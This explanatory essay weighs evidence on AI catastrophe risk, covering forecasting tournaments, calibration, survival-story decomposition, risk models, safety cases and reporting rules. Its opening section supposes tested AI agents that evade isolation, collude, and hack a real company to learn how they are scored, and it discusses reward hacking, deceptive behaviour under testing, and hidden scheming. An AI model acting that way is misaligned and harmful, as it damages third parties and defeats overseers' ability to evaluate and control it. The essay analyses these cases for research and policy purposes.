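Even a dramatic failure might not settle the dispute. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of several hundred AI agents and tries to isolate them from each other. The agents find a way to communicate, and many help break into another company's computers, apparently to learn how the testers score them.

If an AI agent being tested for dangerous abilities attacked a real company to learn how the test was marked, this would show that such tests can themselves do harm. It would also show that repeated fixes had not yet made these models reliably obedient, since a well-aligned agent should not attack a company for that purpose.

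It would be harder to say which side of the main dispute this failure favoured. Barak predicts that visible failures of increasing size will come before any that could kill everyone, and this one would be larger than a chatbot's cheating on a coding task. Barnett and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score in ways its developers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. An interest in the scoring system would fit that description. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to give AIs goals that their makers did not choose, and powerful AIs to pursue those goals in harmful ways. Nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio from the two sides' forecasts unless both had said in advance how likely such a failure was.

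If the agents were trying to find out how someone would score them, they presumably knew they were being tested, and they misbehaved anyway. That would not fit the simplest picture of a deceptive AI, which behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The agents also did not wait until they were powerful enough to avoid discovery. Their behaviour would be some evidence against patient, hidden scheming by these particular agents, but little evidence about more capable systems, which might judge better when to act.

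Barak sees safety in numbers because he expects that among many copies of a model, some will give themselves away. That argument depends on the copies acting independently, and these agents would have cooperated even though the testers had tried to keep them apart. Some would still have given themselves away, but perhaps only after many others had joined in.

Later generations of models could provide better evidence about which side is right than such a failure itself. If Barak is right that lessons carry over from one step to the next, later agents should misbehave less, including in tests they cannot recognise as tests and at tasks the developers were not considering when they made the repairs. If his critics are right, the same faults should keep appearing in new forms wherever the developers did not look. Both sides could say now what results they expect and how far each result would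 change their minds.

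## Whether probabilities of an AI catastrophe can be calibrated

Many people have estimated the chance that AI will destroy humanity, with answers ranging from less than one in 1,000 to one in three or more. A government that wants to act on such an estimate needs some reason to think it is better than a guess. Weather forecasters can point to a record of calibrated forecasts, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

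### Three ways to justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

A forecaster can argue by induction, as a motor insurer does when it predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction by AI. But none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of one.

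A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the chance of one because they know how much rarer larger impacts are and roughly how much energy a catastrophe would take. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming it would need about as much computation as a brain. This assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the AI.

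That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters who can't explain a judgement might still ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not convince us that aliens will land next year.

The first two steps of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are stronger against forecasting the overall chance of a catastrophe than against forecasting its parts. The overall chance is the chance that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress to estimate the first number, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting milestones in AI. But forecasters have no relevant cases or accepted theory for estimating the second.

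### Why scores cannot settle it

Even if people could repeat the experiment, they would need many trials to find the better forecaster. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent per trial, and that one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent. Each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 10. Each safe trial multiplies them by 0.990/0.999, or about 0.991. Taking logarithms, the average gain per trial is

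**0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.990/0.999) ≈ 0.0141**

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 (ln 20, or about 3.00) takes about 213 independent trials on average. If each trial were a planet facing the same risk from AI, we would have to watch 213 planets and see everyone die on about two of them. There would be a 12 per cent chance of seeing no disasters, in which case the evidence would favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1.

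Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general example. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same, except that they never give less than 1 per cent. Suppose the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

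These figures are so large partly because the two people forecast different sets of events, and luck affects each set differently. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 events would be enough with the logarithmic score. That is still far more than anyone will forecast, and only the thousand or so events with a true probability below 1 per cent would help to distinguish the two forecasters.

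The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages uncertain forecasters to report the upper end of their range. But some of this caution is correct. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or one in a million, the probability of disaster to use in a decision is about 1 per cent.

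Very low estimates need justification too. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and said how sure they were. When they put their chance of being wrong at one in a million, they were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. He accepts such confidence about a lottery, because everyone knows how many tickets there are. If nobody has a comparable model of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then nobody can justify calling the risk one in a million either.

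### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to using probabilities of an AI catastrophe in public policy, because they think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think those who want restrictions should have to prove their case. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think restricting AI development might increase the danger.

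One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why governments shouldn't want policies that work well if the risk is high.

A government that declines to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to act to prevent it. Suppose a rule would cost £1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost £10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 1,000. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability makes the same choice as one who thinks the probability is below one in 1,000. Not knowing the probability is not a reason to prefer either choice, but the minister may have other reasons to reject the rule, such as doubting that it would work or thinking it unfair to the people who would pay.

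Where the burden of proof should lie therefore depends partly on which mistake would be worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates what a planner acting for all humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. It finds that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might sometimes prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of calculation. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 per cent risk can seem to justify drastic measures, so an estimate of 1 per cent that has no basis can do a lot of harm.

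### The persuasion tournament

The most thorough attempt to get good estimates of such probabilities was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its 169 participants included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Over about four months they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

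Narayanan and Kapoor report the following estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | A quarter of the group were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's view in debate, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

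Since nobody could check the long-range forecasts in time, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The idea is that if everyone expects the others to think hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this works when thinking harder does not bring anyone closer to the truth. They also point out that people in a later tournament could start from the published medians of this one. The later estimates might then agree more closely without being any more accurate.

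Karger and colleagues think it would be puzzling if people who update by Bayes' rule kept disagreeing so much. They find the disagreement less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when no result will soon show that they were wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

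The first of these findings is weak evidence. Someone who accepts the one-try argument expects little harm until AI becomes powerful enough to take over, so they would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Bayes' rule also does not require people to converge when the arguments they hear are about equally likely whichever side is right. The worried participants' misjudgment of what other people thought is harder to explain in this way.

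### The first results

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
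| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are not independent, because language models improving faster than expected could explain all of them. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result, which is between 2 and 4 to 1.

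Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Their accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that they could predict an unlikely event that does happen.

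The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The result is therefore little help in choosing between an extinction risk of 3 per cent and one of 0.38 per cent.

The surprise about AI progress does not close the gap either. If the median superforecaster had given powerful AI an even chance of arriving by 2100 and then became certain that it would, with nothing else changed, their estimate of extinction would double to 0.76 per cent. That is only a quarter of the experts' median. Most of the gap would have to come from different views about what powerful AI would do.

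A later project by the institute supports this. It brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, who each spent 25 to 100 hours on the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic and the median concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would probably close the gap by only 1.2 points.

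The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question the institute first asked in the summer of 2025, about how AI will affect society by 2040. Repeating it shows whether people change their minds as AI develops. An earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, asked how AI would affect AI research itself, because some experts believe that AI systems that help improve AI will cause an explosion in its capabilities.

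Another survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population and about smaller harms such as losses from cybercrime. Forecasts of the smaller harms may be more useful for now because people will be able to score them.

### Why speculative risks stay frightening

When new evidence changes estimates so little, the initial estimate matters a great deal. Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that a reasonable person will probably end up most worried about the dangers that are hardest to analyse.

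He imagines someone who hears about several possible threats to humanity and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being a major one. Most of these threats are not serious. If research can settle whether a threat is serious, there is a 90 per cent chance that the answer will be reassuring. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, serious people feared that overpopulation would soon cause a collapse, and it later became clear that this was not a major risk. Researchers can study climate change using tested models and historical records. Misaligned AI is much harder to study, so the person's estimate for it stays near 10 per cent even if the true danger is small.

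Garfinkel does not think it irrational to worry more about AI. Suppose there are ten threats that nobody can analyse, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real. On average nine will turn out to be false alarms, and people will look foolish for having feared them. But 10 per cent was still the right estimate for each, because on average one would be real and nobody could tell which. His argument implies that most speculative risks will look worse than they are, but not that people overestimate them on average, so it gives no reason to lower the 10 per cent.

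Two commenters suggested different starting probabilities from Garfinkel's 10 per cent. One said that about 99 per cent of the ideas that had made them think "maybe that could be a huge threat" would later look implausible. Giving those ideas a 1 per cent chance and the rest a 100 per cent chance, they calculated that they should start at about 2 per cent. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible threats, and that he would start below 1 per cent for something like the collapse of honeybees. The other commenter thought 50 per cent might be a reasonable start for any technology more powerful than humans.

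Evidence three times as likely if the danger is real would move these starting points only to about 6, 25 and 75 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters started with high priors. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. This is a good reason not to treat the forecasts being averaged as independent opinions. But Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, and the tournament's superforecasters did underestimate how fast AI would improve.

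### Multiplying the ways to survive

One way to make a guess easier to examine is to break it into parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI.
- Governments ban the research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
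- Some AIs would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each way a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed gets 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the result is about 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent each, it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90 per cent estimates unreasonably confident, given the difficulties they find with each way, and think the risk is at least 5 per cent.

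Their figure is not comparable with the tournament's, because they consider the next few thousand years and count it as destruction if people survive but lose control over their own lives.

The method is correct only if people estimate each chance assuming that the earlier ways have failed, which they can easily forget to do. Someone might judge each of the four ways separately, give each a 50 per cent chance, and multiply. But the ways may succeed or fail for the same reasons. Fierce competition between companies and countries, for example, would make it harder to agree on a ban, to take time over an AI's goals and to keep watch over it.

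Suppose competition is equally likely to be fierce or mild. Each of these three ways has a 10 per cent chance of working if competition is fierce and a 90 per cent chance if it is mild. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but all three fail 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if they were independent. The table shows how such connections change the total.

| Connection between the four ways | Chance that all four fail |
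|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The last two depend on competition | 10% |
| The last three depend on competition | 18% |
| All four succeed or fail together | 50% |

Connections between the safeguards can also lower the risk. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that serious accidents might persuade governments to ban dangerous research. If failures of the other safeguards made a ban likely enough, the chance that all four fail could be much less than 6 per cent. When each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on how the failures are connected.

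The answer also depends on how many ways of avoiding catastrophe people list. Adding a fifth with a 50 per cent chance of working, such as rival AIs keeping each other in check, would halve the estimated probability of catastrophe. A critic can lower the estimate in the same way by splitting the path to disaster into many steps. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding whose estimate to believe.

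### Scenarios and risk models

Insurers sometimes have to prepare for events that have never happened. In one exercise, the United States government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It gave them the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The two groups would then repeat the process. The aim is to imagine possible disasters that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out these disasters, as well as those that people have imagined but not seen.

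There is good reason to separate the job of developing a scenario from the job of estimating its probability, because each added detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. A bomb in Atlanta on a windy Tuesday, for example, is less likely than a bomb in Atlanta. Someone who has spent weeks working out the details will find this hard to notice. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

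The Atlanta exercise, though, shows only that insurers can estimate how much a bomb would cost, with the help of records of buildings, wages and medical bills. They did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. Underwriters asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe would have no more cases to count than anyone else, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty.

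Other researchers divide a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. In one method, analysts estimate how often criminals attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much harm a successful attack does. They then estimate how much AI would change each number. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 to 8 per cent.

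This works best for misuse such as cyberattacks, where analysts have some records. Even there, Jackson and colleagues describe several unsolved problems:

- Most models treat the steps as independent, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be connected.
- Analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, so their totals may be lower limits on the risk.
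- Attackers and defenders keep adapting, while most models describe a single moment.
- Few people know enough about both AI and the particular danger to supply the estimates. Some researchers use language models to imitate experts, but the imitations may share the faults of the systems under study.

The hardest problem is checking the result. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but a catastrophe model is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model separately, seeing how much its estimates change when its assumptions change, and comparing models built in different ways. Even if two models give different estimates of a risk, the same precaution may reduce it most in both, and a government may only need to know which precaution that is.

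### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might use tests to argue that its model lacks the ability to do serious harm. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that safeguards would prevent such harm or that the model would not attempt it. These claims are harder to support if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

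Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict development. Suppose a law required a company to present a safety case before it could continue training its most capable models. The company would have to use evidence from earlier versions to argue that a system that did not exist yet would be safe, and explain why that evidence still applied. It would not be enough that nobody had shown the training to be dangerous. If the standard of proof were too high, the law would become the demand for trial without error that Wildavsky opposed.

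A regulator applying such a law would still need numbers, because it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how likely the argument is to contain a mistake. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that safety cases do not try to cover every way in which things could go wrong, or to estimate how likely each is. They want developers to build risk models first and use the results as evidence in their safety cases. They also note that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against particular failures. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees, because they do not understand how their models work well enough.

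### Rules that produce evidence

Governments have to make some decisions before these methods mature. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in January 2025, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it.

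Some rules ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The experts at the workshop complained that companies tend to publicise successes rather than failures, that nobody documents near misses well, and that developers report test results in ways that make them hard to compare. A law could require companies to report serious incidents and near misses, and to publish their tests in a standard form. Jackson and colleagues mention as examples New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and a California law that requires developers to publish assessments of risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

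Rules of this kind should appeal to people with very different estimates. They impose a fairly small burden, so they could meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition of being worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should want them too, but will probably think they are not enough. Near-miss reports can cover only failures that somebody notices, and may come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

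Evidence is also of little use to a government that has not decided how it would respond to it. A law could state in advance which findings would tighten the rules and which would loosen them. For example, it could require a company to stop training if its model attacked a real computer system during a test, and allow fewer inspections after several generations of models had passed tests they could not recognise as tests. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on such conditions.
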